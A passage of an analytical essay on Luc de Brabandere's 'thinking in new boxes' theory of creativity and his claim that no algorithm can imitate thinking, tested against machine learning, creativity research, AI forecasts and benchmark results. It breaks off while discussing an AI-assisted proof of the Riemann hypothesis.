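# Luc de Brabandere on the limits of machine intelligence compared with human thought and creativity

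## How de Brabandere says people think

Luc de Brabandere is a Belgian engineer and philosopher who teaches executives how to think and argues that no algorithm can think for them. He bases this argument on a theory of human thinking that he developed as a consultant, years before ChatGPT. He studied applied mathematics at the Catholic University of Louvain, worked in computing at the Générale de Banque until 1989 and was general manager of the Brussels Stock Exchange in 1990 and 1991. He then left finance and spent nine years on philosophy, he told Stuart (2019) in *The Business of New Ideas*. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, lists him as a partner from 2001 to 2008 and a Fellow until 2017 in its profile *Luc de Brabandere*. He has written more than twenty books, three of which are relevant here. *The Forgotten Half of Change* (2005) is about perception. *Thinking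 in New Boxes* (2013), written with his BCG colleague Alan Iny, gives the fullest account of the theory for business. *The Art of Thinking in a Digital World* (2025), written with Lina Benmehrez and Jonas Leyder, extends the theory to computers. Its publisher, Peter Lang, dates publication to November 2024, although the copyright year is 2025.

### Boxes

De Brabandere calls a set of simplifications that a person holds about something a "box". In *Thinking in New Boxes*, he and Iny point out that a rainbow is a continuous spectrum, which observers divide into seven bands. He likes to ask audiences how many colours a rainbow has, and nearly everyone answers seven. The bands are useful because anyone who has learned them can draw a rainbow. Companies use market segments in the same way. A chief executive with ten million clients may know a thousand of them, so she sorts the rest into groups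 and thinks about the groups.

Boxes vary in size. A small one might be "the coffee shops in my neighborhood", and a larger one might be a judgement such as "our customers love chocolate". The largest are paradigms, such as democracy, which people can think within for a lifetime without noticing. Boxes are also vague. In an essay for BCG, de Brabandere observes that people can picture the front of the Parthenon without knowing that it has eight columns.

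De Brabandere's symbol for this is René Magritte's painting of a pipe, with "This is not a pipe" written beneath it in French. *The art of thinking in a digital world* (Haanaes and de Brabandere, 2026) recounts a conversation with a former BCG colleague in which he argued that every mental model is a picture of that kind. Market segments are not markets, and accounting is not finance, and people get into trouble when they forget the difference.

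De Brabandere told Stuart that no box is true or false, and that the only way to judge one is by its usefulness. Data cannot settle the choice either, since a shopkeeper who counts the customers who come in at night has already picked "at night" as a category. Judging boxes by their usefulness works well for the rainbow, which one could divide into six colours or twelve without making a mistake. It works less well for another example in the 2013 book, in which a diner sees a grey-haired man in a good suit come into a restaurant with a much younger woman, and takes them for father and daughter. When they hold hands, the diner decides that they are married. The first guess was wrong, whether or not it was useful. De Brabandere and Iny use the same word for categories and for beliefs about the facts, although further observation can refute only the beliefs.

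### Why a new box and not "outside the box"

Since the 1960s, trainers have told managers to "think outside the box". De Brabandere and Iny object that getting out of a box is hard, that people use so many boxes at once that they cannot tell which one to leave, and that anyone who gets out still needs somewhere to go.

The last complaint contains most of the theory. An executive at a Chicago bank might be told at a workshop to think outside the box. The trainer wants her to drop an assumption about banks, but she then needs another assumption before she can think anything definite about her business. She can leave any particular box only by moving into another. The authors compare the usual advice to telling drivers to keep off the highway without telling them which roads to take.

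The claim is partly true by definition, because de Brabandere and Iny count ideas, theories, patterns, categories and strategies as boxes, and it would be hard to describe a thought outside all of them. The practical part is more substantive. People who don't deliberately choose a new box will acquire one unconsciously, and may keep using it long after the world has changed. The book's mascot, a Labrador named Sartre, used to jump the fence around his farm and still jumps at the same spot now that the fence is gone.

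### From pens to disposable objects

De Brabandere's favourite case is Bic, the French pen maker. Suppose its managers meet to find new products and think of Bic as a pen company. They will come up with pens in two or three colours, or pens with gold trim, an eraser or a client's logo. Because they are only asking what other pens Bic could make, they might never propose a razor, however long they met.

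Now suppose the managers describe the company differently. A Bic pen is also a cheap plastic object that people use for a while and throw away. If Bic is in the business of disposable objects, the managers can ask what other disposable objects to make, and a lighter and a razor are fairly obvious answers. Neither the pen nor the company's skill at making plastic things cheaply has changed. BCG (2013), in a booklet promoting the book, dates the old mindset to about 1972 and the new one to about 1973.

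The products did arrive in that order. According to the company history, *Simple and Joyful*, BIC launched the Cristal ballpoint in 1950, a four-colour pen in 1970, felt pens in 1972, its first lighter in 1973 and its first razor in 1975. BIC also had a skill to carry over from pens, which was moulding plastic. In the 1940s its founder, Marcel Bich, had bought a plastic injection mould and cut the cost of a penholder body from 100 francs to 5.

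Other entries in the same chronology fit less well. In 1970 Bic bought 72.5% of Guy Laroche, a haute couture house, a purchase that neither "pens" nor "disposable objects" would have suggested. The managers were evidently looking beyond pens before the lighter, and in more than one direction. Later ventures had mixed results. Bic launched a perfume in 1988 and dropped it in 1991. Its mobile phone came out in 2008 and had its last edition in 2010, although in 2013 the publisher's blurb for de Brabandere and Iny still listed phones among the products of the new box. The name of the box also varies between tellings, from "disposable" to "consumer goods". De Brabandere's story is best read as a reconstruction. It explains clearly how a new description could lead a pen maker to consider razors, but the dates don't show whether Bic's managers adopted that description before they thought of the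 lighter.

### Induction, deduction and abduction

De Brabandere calls making a box "induction" and using one "deduction". Logicians use both words more narrowly, and they have a third, "abduction", that he needs more than he acknowledges. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished the three in an 1878 paper, available from Project Gutenberg, using a bag of beans as an example.

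| Inference | What one starts from | What one concludes | Is the conclusion certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in this bag is white, and this handful came from the bag | The handful is white | Yes, if the premises are true |
| Induction | This handful came from the bag, and it is white | Every bean in the bag is white | No |
| Hypothesis, later "abduction" | Every bean in this bag is white, and the handful on the table is white | The handful came from this bag | No |

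People use induction to infer more of the same from what they have seen, and abduction to infer something of a different kind, often something nobody could observe. For example, people who find fish fossils far inland use abduction when they suppose that the sea once covered the land. Induction would only lead them to expect more fossils.

Peirce came to think that abduction was "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. In his pattern, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. Peirce's pattern helps us judge when a new idea is worth considering, but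 it doesn't explain where the idea came from, which is the question that interests de Brabandere.

Porchlight Books' *Jack Covert Selects* (2013) quotes de Brabandere's distinction from the book: "Deduction uses existing boxes; induction creates new ones." On this account, a marketer uses induction to invent customer types and deduction to write advertisements for them. De Brabandere and Iny attribute the iPhone to induction. Their example of deduction is the video-by-mail service that the rental chain Blockbuster launched to compete with Netflix, as Giammona (2013) reports in *Can you learn how to find your own eureka moment?*.

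De Brabandere calls the Blockbuster case deduction only in the sense that the company's managers took their line of business as given. A logician would not call it deduction, because renting videos does not entail sending them by post, and the managers could have done many other things. The labels also reflect some hindsight, since he and Iny applied them when everyone knew which product had won.

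De Brabandere uses "induction" even more broadly, for at least three operations. Concluding from past sales that "our customers love chocolate" is induction in the ordinary sense, generalizing from a sample. The diner who sees a father and daughter is forming a hypothesis to explain what is in front of him. Bic's managers, in de Brabandere's account, were reframing: they replaced the box through which they saw the company, while the company stayed the same. Every Cristal it had ever sold was both a pen and a disposable object, so no sample of its products, however large, could have favoured one description over the other. Peirce comes close to the Bic case when he writes that hypothesis puts "a single conception" in the place of a "complicated tangle of predicates". But his hypotheses explain something and can turn out false, whereas "we make disposable objects" was as true of Bic in 1960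 as in 1973. When de Brabandere says that someone can or cannot "induce", the answer may depend on which of the three operations he means.

### Five steps and two strokes

*Thinking in New Boxes*, a business manual, turns the theory into a five-step procedure. BCG gives a principle for each step.

1. Doubt everything. All ideas are working hypotheses, so people begin by writing down the boxes they already use.
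2. Probe the possible. Ideas come from the world, so they study customers, competitors and long-term trends. Research alone will not produce a new box.
3. Diverge. No idea is born good, and the best way to find a good one is to have a lot of them.
4. Converge. People cannot act on an idea that keeps moving, so they choose one and freeze it for a time.
5. Reevaluate, relentlessly. No idea stays good forever.

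The third and fourth steps draw on de Brabandere's picture of the brain as a two-stroke engine. It imagines, dreams and suggests on the first stroke, then compares, sorts and decides on the second. In his BCG essay, he writes that companies know the value of the second stroke, but that the first is "the one that really matters". The two should not happen at the same time, and he has people practice separating them by answering a new idea with "yes, and" where they would normally say "yes, but".

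The essay describes a workshop at Champagne De Castellane, which wanted to sell more champagne. Over three days, its executives had to discuss the business without using words like "drink", "bottle", "alcohol" or "champagne". This made them describe the product by its purpose, and they decided that the company helped parties to succeed. They then quickly thought of a plastic bag strong enough to carry the bottle and a few pounds of ice, a booklet on how to write a speech, and a wooden crate that turned into a board for chess or backgammon. De Brabandere estimates that about 80 percent of the effort went into finding the box. He says some of these ideas helped the company to increase its sales, but he gives no figures and has an interest in showing that such workshops are valuable.

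The method gives little guidance on timing. Giammona asks how a company with healthy profits can know that its box has gone stale, and how it can tell a bold change from an expensive mistake. De Brabandere more or less concedes the point. He told Stuart that there is no science to selecting boxes. He recommends a standing habit of doubt, which he regards as a job for people.

### To change is to change twice

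De Brabandere says that innovation changes the world, while creativity changes how someone sees it. His example of creativity without innovation is Newton, who changed how people saw the solar system but not the solar system itself. Most companies need both. De Brabandere, Benmehrez and Leyder (2025), an extract from the latest book, describes how the two alternate. A strategy sets off a wave of innovations, each an improvement on the last. The wave eventually runs out because nobody can keep adding colours to a pen, for example, forever. Someone then has to see the business differently, and the new strategy sets off a second wave of innovations that the first could never have produced.

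His slogan for this is "To change is to change twice". A man who is always late can walk faster or book fewer meetings, but he will go on being late unless he also changes his attitude to punctuality. When companies A and B merge into company C, company C does not really exist while the staff still think of themselves as ex-A and ex-B. Haanaes and de Brabandere say the change of view has to come first, but the book extract allows that one of the old innovations may itself bring about the new view. That seems closer to what happens in practice, since Bic may well have learned what kind of company it was by selling lighters.

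These definitions are stricter than the everyday ones. Most people would call a clever new pen creative, but de Brabandere would call it an innovation, however original, as long as its designers still thought of themselves as making pens.

His latest book divides thinking into three modes, logical, creative and critical, which Peter Lang matches to his three careers as computer engineer, creativity consultant and corporate philosopher. Logical thinking means working within a box, creative thinking means finding another, and critical thinking means questioning whether the current one deserves any trust. It often does not, because people take mental shortcuts without noticing: "Cognitive bias is the price we pay for speed," he says in Haanaes and de Brabandere. As a remedy, he recommends precision without numbers. A doctor who tells a cyclist not to ride too fast gives no useful guidance, and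 de Brabandere thinks a limit of 145 heartbeats a minute is no better. He would have the doctor tell the cyclist to ride only as fast as he can while still holding a conversation.

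## Whether an algorithm can imitate thinking

"You will never imitate thinking with an algorithm," de Brabandere says in the March 2026 conversation he published with Haanaes. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, so his claim applies to every computer program. He uses the line to encourage executives, who he thinks should treat AI as "a reason to think more", and does not prove it. The article describes two limits of AI. A machine cannot escape its own programming, and de Brabandere does not want to give machines responsibility. The second limit is about what people should hand over to machines, and it could hold even if machines thought very well. Any support for "never" therefore has to come from the first, which he develops in his writing on the history of computers.

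### How deduction became mechanical

De Brabandere (2020), in *Homo informaticus*, an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, traces computing back to Plato and Aristotle. He writes that to program a computer is "to simulate thought", which we can do only if we first "understand, dismantle and disassemble" thoughts. Logic and mathematics developed separately from antiquity, and he presents the history of computing as a long effort to join them. Ramon Llull, a missionary from Majorca, had the idea of uniting the two in the thirteenth century. Gottfried Leibniz later took it up, wondering why two fields that both sought undeniable truths had stayed apart.

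The full union never happened, but de Brabandere credits three people with smaller ones. René Descartes joined algebra to geometry, George Boole joined algebra to logic, and Claude Shannon joined binary calculation to relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Together, Boole and Shannon made deduction mechanical. A machine can now work through Peirce's example, in which every bean in the bag is white and this bean came from the bag, so this bean is white.

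Boole's method replaces the sentences with symbols that can only equal 1 or 0. Let *b* be 1 if the bean came from the bag and 0 if it did not, and let *w* be 1 if the bean is white and 0 if it is not. Multiplication does the job of "and", because *b* × *w* equals 1 only when both symbols do. Subtracting from 1 does the job of "not". "Every bean in the bag is white" means that no bean is both from the bag and not white:

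*b* × (1 − *w*) = 0

This bean came from the bag, so *b* = 1. The equation then becomes 1 − *w* = 0. Someone who had never seen a bean could solve this to get *w* = 1, which means the bean is white.

Shannon showed in his 1937 master's thesis that switches obey the same algebra. Let a closed switch be 1 and an open one 0. Current passes through two switches in a row only if both are closed, which is "and". It passes through two switches side by side if either is closed, which is "or". An engineer can therefore wire up a lamp that lights only if the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The current has to pass through three stages:

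- a switch that closes if the bean came from the bag;
- two switches side by side, one of which closes if the bean did *not* come from the bag and the other if it is white (together they express "every bean in the bag is white");
- a switch that closes if the bean is *not* white.

| The bean | "From the bag" switch | Side-by-side pair | "Not white" switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the bag, white | Closed | Lets current through | Open | Off |
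| From the bag, not white | Closed | Blocks current | Closed | Off |
| Not from the bag, white | Open | Lets current through | Open | Off |
| Not from the bag, not white | Open | Lets current through | Closed | Off |

The lamp never lights, so the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, which makes the deduction valid. If the engineer replaces the middle pair with plain wire, which drops the premise about the bag, the lamp lights for a non-white bean from the bag, so the conclusion no longer follows. A relay's output can operate other relays, so engineers can link any number of such steps.

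This much fits de Brabandere's account well, since somebody had to analyze the inference before anybody could build it. He adds that Leibniz's full dream "will never come true", because the true and the demonstrable will always remain distinct. He presumably has in mind Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem limits what either a person or a machine can prove from fixed axioms. To show that machines alone are limited, de Brabandere would have to show that people can reliably recognize truths that no algorithm could reach, and his remark about Leibniz does not attempt this.

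### From "taken apart" to "never"

De Brabandere described programming as simulating thought in 2020, but said in 2026 that no algorithm will ever imitate thinking. The two statements are compatible if computers simulate only the part of thinking that people have managed to analyse. He suggests this in an undated Worldcrunch op-ed, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Simply Impossible*. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, he lists musical, bodily, emotional, visual and linguistic intelligence besides the logical kind, and writes that "almost none of these functions can be programmed".

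1. A computer can simulate a kind of thought only after someone has taken that kind of thought apart. (His, from *Homo informaticus*.)
2. Thinking includes much besides deduction, such as a feeling for language and for other people. (His, from the op-ed.)
3. Nobody will ever take all of these other kinds of thought apart. (Reconstructed. He says that almost none of them can be programmed, but does not say why.)
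4. Therefore no algorithm will ever imitate thinking. (His, from 2026.)

The argument is valid, but it depends on the reconstructed premise, which de Brabandere supports only with contrasts. He says a computer can recognize a face but cannot find it beautiful, has memory but no memories, and can learn from its mistakes but cannot regret them. These contrasts are well put, but they don't show that analysis must fail. Analysis has failed so far, but that is weak evidence that it always will, since more than five centuries passed between Llull's idea and Boole's algebra.

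### Programs whose rules nobody wrote

Machine learning is a more direct problem, because it casts doubt on whether anyone needs to break a thought into parts. A language model, which produces text, code and reasoning on request, begins as a program containing billions of random numbers. The program reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next word, calculates how to adjust each number slightly to improve the prediction, and makes those adjustments. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and further training rewards good answers. Engineers design the network and the training procedure, but they do not write rules for translating a joke or consoling a friend, which nobody knows how to write.

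The finished model is still an algorithm, since it consists of exact arithmetical steps. An algorithm can therefore do things that no one had analysed beforehand, so the first premise is false as it stands. De Brabandere's own example of face recognition shows this, because the systems that do it well learned from labelled photographs, and no programmer could have described a face to them in rules. The anthropologist Paul Jorion gives another example in *Paul Jorion* (2024), an interview with the Belgian newspaper L'Écho. The program AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go after studying games that people had played. A successor learned from the rules alone and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Its designers had analysed how to learn Go but not how to play it well.

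De Brabandere could reply that the analysis has only moved up a level, and that a trained machine is still limited by the procedure that trained it. That is true, but it is no longer enough to prove his conclusion. He would now need to show that some part of thinking cannot be learned from examples or from trial and error, which is different from saying that nobody can write it down.

A better reply, from a contributor to Public Seminar (2025), is that every computer, including any form of AI, handles data through necessary deductions or probabilities. It works only on syntax, the rules for combining symbols, and never on semantics, what the symbols mean. The contributor thinks an argument by the philosopher John Searle still stands. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. People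 outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

The argument from meaning is the best one open to de Brabandere because it applies equally to written and trained programs. But if it works, it shows that an algorithm does not think, not that an algorithm cannot imitate thinking. In fact, it assumes that the imitation succeeds. The man in the room gives perfectly good answers, and the contributor to Public Seminar says that computers do "extraordinary things syntactically".

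A stronger premise would rule out the imitation as well. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. They conclude that machines cannot equal human intelligence. If they are right, it makes no difference whether engineers write the model by hand or train it.

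Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model of the brain may not be necessary. De Brabandere judges every other model by its usefulness, so he would find it hard to insist that a machine's model of thinking must be perfect to succeed.

### Turing's test and its reversal

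In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. *L’humain est-il une machine* (2015) describes a version in which an examiner uses a keyboard and screen to talk with a hidden partner, then guesses whether the partner is a person or a machine pretending to be one. A machine passes if it fools examiners more than half the time. The conversation can cover any subject, including emotions, but the rules don't specify how many rounds a machine must win or how expert the examiners should be. Because the examiner judges only the answers, a machine could pass without feeling anything. The test would not detect that difference between machines and people, which is the one de Brabandere cares about.

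De Brabandere reverses the Turing test in his 2019 book *Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale*, calling his version the "Ringtur" test. In a review for *Livres lus*, Debongnie (2019) places the test in a chapter on people and machines, alongside a robot facing a sunset, but does not explain what either is meant to show. The name swaps Turing's syllables, but the test itself could be reversed in more than one way. A machine could act as the examiner, or a person could try to pass for a machine. In *A Reverse Turing Test* (2025), a virtual reality installation, visitors have to hide that they are the only human among AI systems. The robot may be another example of a machine that registers something without finding it beautiful, but that is a guess, and neither example can support his argument here.

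### General AI and the forecasts

De Brabandere says little in these pieces about general AI, a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, or about superhuman AI, which would do it better than anyone. He comes closest in the op-ed, where he writes that intelligence is human in "its very essence" and that nothing artificial can recreate it. He also complains that a "myth" about AI returns each time a computer wins at a game. If intelligence is human by definition, no machine will ever have it, but we can't infer from that definition what machines will be able to do.

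L'Écho contrasts his views with those of Jorion, who believes that AI overtook human intelligence on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the interviewer, de Brabandere holds that a computer can simulate discomfort but cannot feel it, and that it can imitate emotions better and better while remaining a pile of metal and plastic. Jorion replies that this was all true until GPT-4, and that he considers the machine already conscious. His evidence includes a poem that the machine wrote on its third try, which he considers better than one by Jacques Prévert. The poem's quality does little to show that the machine feels anything, which is what de Brabandere denies.

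If de Brabandere grants that machines imitate emotions better and better, it is hard to see why they could never imitate thinking. He may be using "imitate" loosely in 2026, to mean "reproduce the real thing". His "never" could then mean either of two things:

- No algorithm will ever do the work of thought, by producing results as good as those that people produce by thinking.
- No algorithm will ever think, however good its results are.

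Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do human work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a November 2026 debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Their estimates differ by about a decade, but even Erdil expects full automation eventually. De Brabandere advises executives to spend little time on forecasting and to prepare for the future instead.

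The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do some of this work. Evaluators give the agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and count how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system still falls short on more than half the projects, so AI cannot yet replace freelancers on all of this work. But such a large rise in about a year makes it very hard to defend the claim that AI will never be able to do it.

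The index does not show whether the machine thinks. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview by Fontevecchia (2026) for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, the philosopher holds that AI is a form of agency without intelligence, since it acts and produces effects without understanding anything. Even a score of 100% would be compatible with this view. De Brabandere could adopt it and keep most of his contrasts between humans and machines, because beauty, memories and regret all concern what it is like to be someone.

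The op-ed's contrast that a computer "can compare ideas, but it cannot have an idea" does not fit so easily, because people can judge an idea without knowing what its author felt. De Brabandere's favourite test case is the title of a novel. In 2024 L'Écho reported his view that a machine would never come up with a good one. Two years later, in the conversation with Haanaes, he describes a writer who finishes a 300-page novel and asks ChatGPT for titles. It offers some that the writer might never have considered, and de Brabandere now reserves only the final choice for the writer, because "you cannot choose a title for a novel with 100% rational reasoning". But if the writer picks a good title from the list, ChatGPT still came up with it.

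## Whether a machine can make a new box

The first limit de Brabandere sets on AI is creativity. Haanaes and de Brabandere write that a machine can find patterns and produce options but cannot drop the assumptions it works from. This is the article's narration, not a quotation from him. A blunter version, "Innovation can be automated. Creativity can't", is also a reporter's wording, from *Creativity isn't a nice to have. It's a survival skill* (Claeys, 2025), an account of de Brabandere's talk at an event called Innovation Day. In his own Worldcrunch op-ed, de Brabandere writes that computers can help people find information, "but they won't tell us what to look for".

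De Brabandere has a reason to doubt that anyone could program creativity. He told Stuart that he searched for its rules for many years and gave up. Some people get great ideas in the shower and others in meetings, and some people with good ideas know nothing about the subject. If creativity has no rules, nobody can write them into a program. But machines have learned to do things that nobody could write rules for, so he needs a further argument.

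1. To create is to replace the box through which one sees something. Claeys describes this as recovering the freedom to "induce differently".
2. A machine only deduces inside boxes that people gave it, or recombines what it finds there.
3. Neither deducing nor recombining produces a new box.
4. Therefore a machine cannot create.

De Brabandere's argument starts from a strict definition of creativity, so a fine machine-made symphony in an established style does not refute it. The argument depends on what machines do and whether that can ever produce a new box.

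### The car exercise

De Brabandere gives audiences two unfinished sentences. The first begins "An example of a car is…", while the second turns this round and begins "The car is an example of…". According to Capacity Building Solutions' *Reinventing creative thinking*, a summary of one of his video talks, people give a few typical answers to the first and much more varied answers to the second.

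People complete the first sentence by listing makes and models, which are members of the category they were given. To complete the second, they have to find categories for the car themselves. The same car is an example of a vehicle, a status symbol, a large purchase, a cause of air pollution and a place to listen to the radio. In de Brabandere's account of Bic, the managers completed "The pen is an example of…" with "a disposable object".

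A language model would do well at this. Within seconds, it can list a hundred ways to finish the second sentence, including many that a human audience would miss. De Brabandere could reply that the model learned from text in which people had already called cars status symbols. But the people in his audience also learned that category from others, and Bic's managers did not invent the idea of a disposable object.

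He could argue more plausibly that finishing the sentence is easier than picking out a useful answer. Most of the hundred answers would be useless to a car maker, whereas Bic gained by noticing that one category suited its factories. A fairer test would give a model the details of a company whose history is not in its training data and ask it to propose new descriptions of the business. Managers could then rate these alongside proposals from a human workshop, without knowing which were which. Bic would not work for this test because its story is in the models' training data.

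In a similar example from de Brabandere's op-ed, schoolchildren had to complete "The cat has … legs and the bird …". All but one wrote "four" and "two". The other child wrote that the cat had pain in his legs and the bird was sad about it. Given only the worksheet, a language model would probably write "four" and "two", since its training rewards the answers people expect, but it can produce dozens of unusual answers on request. The child did so unprompted, which is a real difference in default behavior, but one line of instruction removes it, so it hardly counts as a limit on what machines can do.

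Claeys ends with a method for changing a mental model. A team lists its assumptions, inverts one of them, works out what would follow, and tries the result on something small. One suggested inversion is "We're not a product company, we're a data company". De Brabandere gave very similar advice in the talk, where he said the water brand San Pellegrino should think of itself as an information company. A language model can carry out at least the first three steps, so a machine following this method could have arrived at his suggestion.

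### The zigzag

De Brabandere calls some changes of direction "zigzags". According to Debongnie's review of the 2019 book, his example is the Michelin guide, which began as a list of places to get Michelin tyres repaired and became a guide to restaurants. Debongnie adds the example of Cartoonbase, the company de Brabandere co-founded, which started as a database of cartoons and moved to making videos for businesses.

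If Michelin had asked a language model for the best possible list of tyre repairers in the early days of motoring, the model would have produced a longer and more accurate list, with no restaurants in it. If Michelin had asked how to sell more tyres, the model could have reasoned that driving wears out tyres and that people will drive a long way for a good dinner. Whether a machine can zigzag therefore depends partly on how broadly someone states the goal. The same is true of employees, who might also list only garages if their manager asked only for garages.

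### Do machines only deduce?

In the logicians' sense, machine learning is induction, because the program generalizes from observed cases. Cornuéjols (2016), in *L'induction*, a lecture for AI researchers, lists the perceptron among the approaches to induction. The perceptron is a simple learning program from the 1950s that sorts things into two classes. A shop might use one to predict which customers will buy chocolate, giving it two numbers for each customer, such as age (*x*₁) and visits last month (*x*₂). The program calculates

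*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

and predicts a purchase if the result is above zero. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* can start at zero. When the program misses a buyer, it adds that customer's numbers to the weights and 1 to *b*. When it wrongly predicts a purchase, it subtracts them. If some rule of this form separates buyers from the rest, the program will eventually find one, although nobody wrote it.

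De Brabandere's claim must therefore rest on his own sense of induction, which is choosing the categories. The shopkeeper chose to record age and visits, and to predict who "buys chocolate". De Brabandere makes the same point about counting the customers who come in "at night".

But software can form categories too. Claeys reports that de Brabandere counts dividing an audience into segments as induction, and a common method called *k*-means does this without any list of segments to start from:

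1. It places a chosen number of centres, say five, among the customers' data.
2. It assigns each customer to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its customers.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

The resulting groups may not match any category the marketing department had already named. De Brabandere could say that people still chose the measurements and the number of groups. That is true of *k*-means, but less true when a marketer asks a language model what to measure and how many segments to use.

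A more general argument would be that every learning machine starts from assumptions that somebody built in. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Cornuéjols's lecture covers, supports this. Suppose someone has seen three swans, all white, and wants to predict whether a fourth is white or black. If every possible colouring of the four swans is equally likely, the fourth is white in half of the remaining cases, so a program that predicts "white" does no better than one that predicts "black". The theorem extends this to all learning methods, which perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible world. A program can learn only if it assumes that some worlds are more likely than others, for example those in which similar things tend to behave alike.

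The theorem also applies to people, and de Brabandere would agree, since he thinks people can leave one box only for another. So having assumptions cannot disqualify machines. He would have to show that people can exchange one assumption for another and machines cannot. But a language model will produce an argument from one premise and then from its opposite whenever a user asks.

Linas Jašinauskas, a Lithuanian scholar of education, holds instead that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models, is deterministic, while human creative reasoning is not. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, in *A taxonomy of thinking*, points out that computers are deterministic but that programmers can easily make them simulate nondeterminism. Language models usually do this by picking at random among the likelier next words. Determinism therefore can't be what stops a machine from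 having a good idea, though random choice doesn't make an idea good.

### Can recombining produce a new box?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). The pen maker example in the table is not hers.

| Kind | What happens | At a pen maker |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Someone joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | A pen with a torch in it |
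| Exploratory | Someone works through what a set of rules allows | Pens in every colour and width |
| Transformational | Someone changes a rule, so that ideas which were impossible become possible | Dropping the rule that the company's products must write |

Creativity as de Brabandere describes it is closest to the transformational kind. But in his account, Bic's managers changed the rule by joining two familiar ideas, their own company and disposable objects. If joining familiar ideas can't produce a new box, then Bic never made one, and he loses his favourite example. If it can, he has to explain why a machine that recombines ideas couldn't do the same.

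In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden wrote that programs could generate ideas in all three ways, and she expected judging the ideas to be harder to automate than producing them.

Johnson-Laird points out that if each thought came only from a link already formed in memory, nobody would ever have a new one. The same would be true of a machine that only stored such links, and this might help de Brabandere's case if language models worked that way. But they regularly write sentences that nobody has written before, so they are not limited in this way.

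In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, to explain why recombining might fall short. He takes human creativity to be a fresh way of seeing things, and argues that only a being with a living body, in contact with its surroundings, is capable of it. His definition is close to de Brabandere's, and his argument would rule out this kind of creativity in any language model. However, de Brabandere's workshops consist mostly of talk. The executives at De Castellane found their new box by avoiding a few words for three days. They had also drunk champagne and been to parties, and perhaps nobody could have found that box without such experience. But language models have learned from a vast number of descriptions of parties, and Zappulli would need to show why descriptions are not enough.

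### Larson's argument from abduction

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a related case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), though he accepts that machines can induce. He argues that traditional programs deduce and machine learning adds induction, but people make sense of everyday life through abduction, by guessing at explanations. Someone who sees a wet street under a clear sky may think of a burst pipe, even if rain caused every wet street she remembers. Larson holds that no mixture of deduction and induction amounts to abduction, and that nobody knows how to build general AI because nobody knows how to program abduction.

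Larson's claim fits the evidence better than the claim that machines only deduce. It is also more cautious than de Brabandere's "never", because Larson says only that no route is known. But it has held up poorly. Programmers now routinely ask language models why their software is failing, and the models suggest causes that turn out to be right. Larson could answer that the models are reusing explanations from their training text. Testing that would require a puzzle whose solution was not in the text.

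### Ten unrelated words

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on a short task of the kind psychologists often use to measure creativity. Each participant lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and software scores how far apart their meanings are. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. The models are several generations old, so the ranking may well have changed.

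De Brabandere could accept a win by either people or machines, because the instructions define in advance what makes a good list. Both work within those instructions, so neither has to change a box to get a high score.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much harder case for de Brabandere. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independent checking programs accepted it without errors. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in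 2035.

Alpöge contributed much of the framing. Mathematicians had long ago proved a related version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points. The method is hard to copy for whole numbers because it would require something like differentiating them. Alpöge was working on how to combine two ideas that had already been combined in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a part of number theory where the same combination might work.

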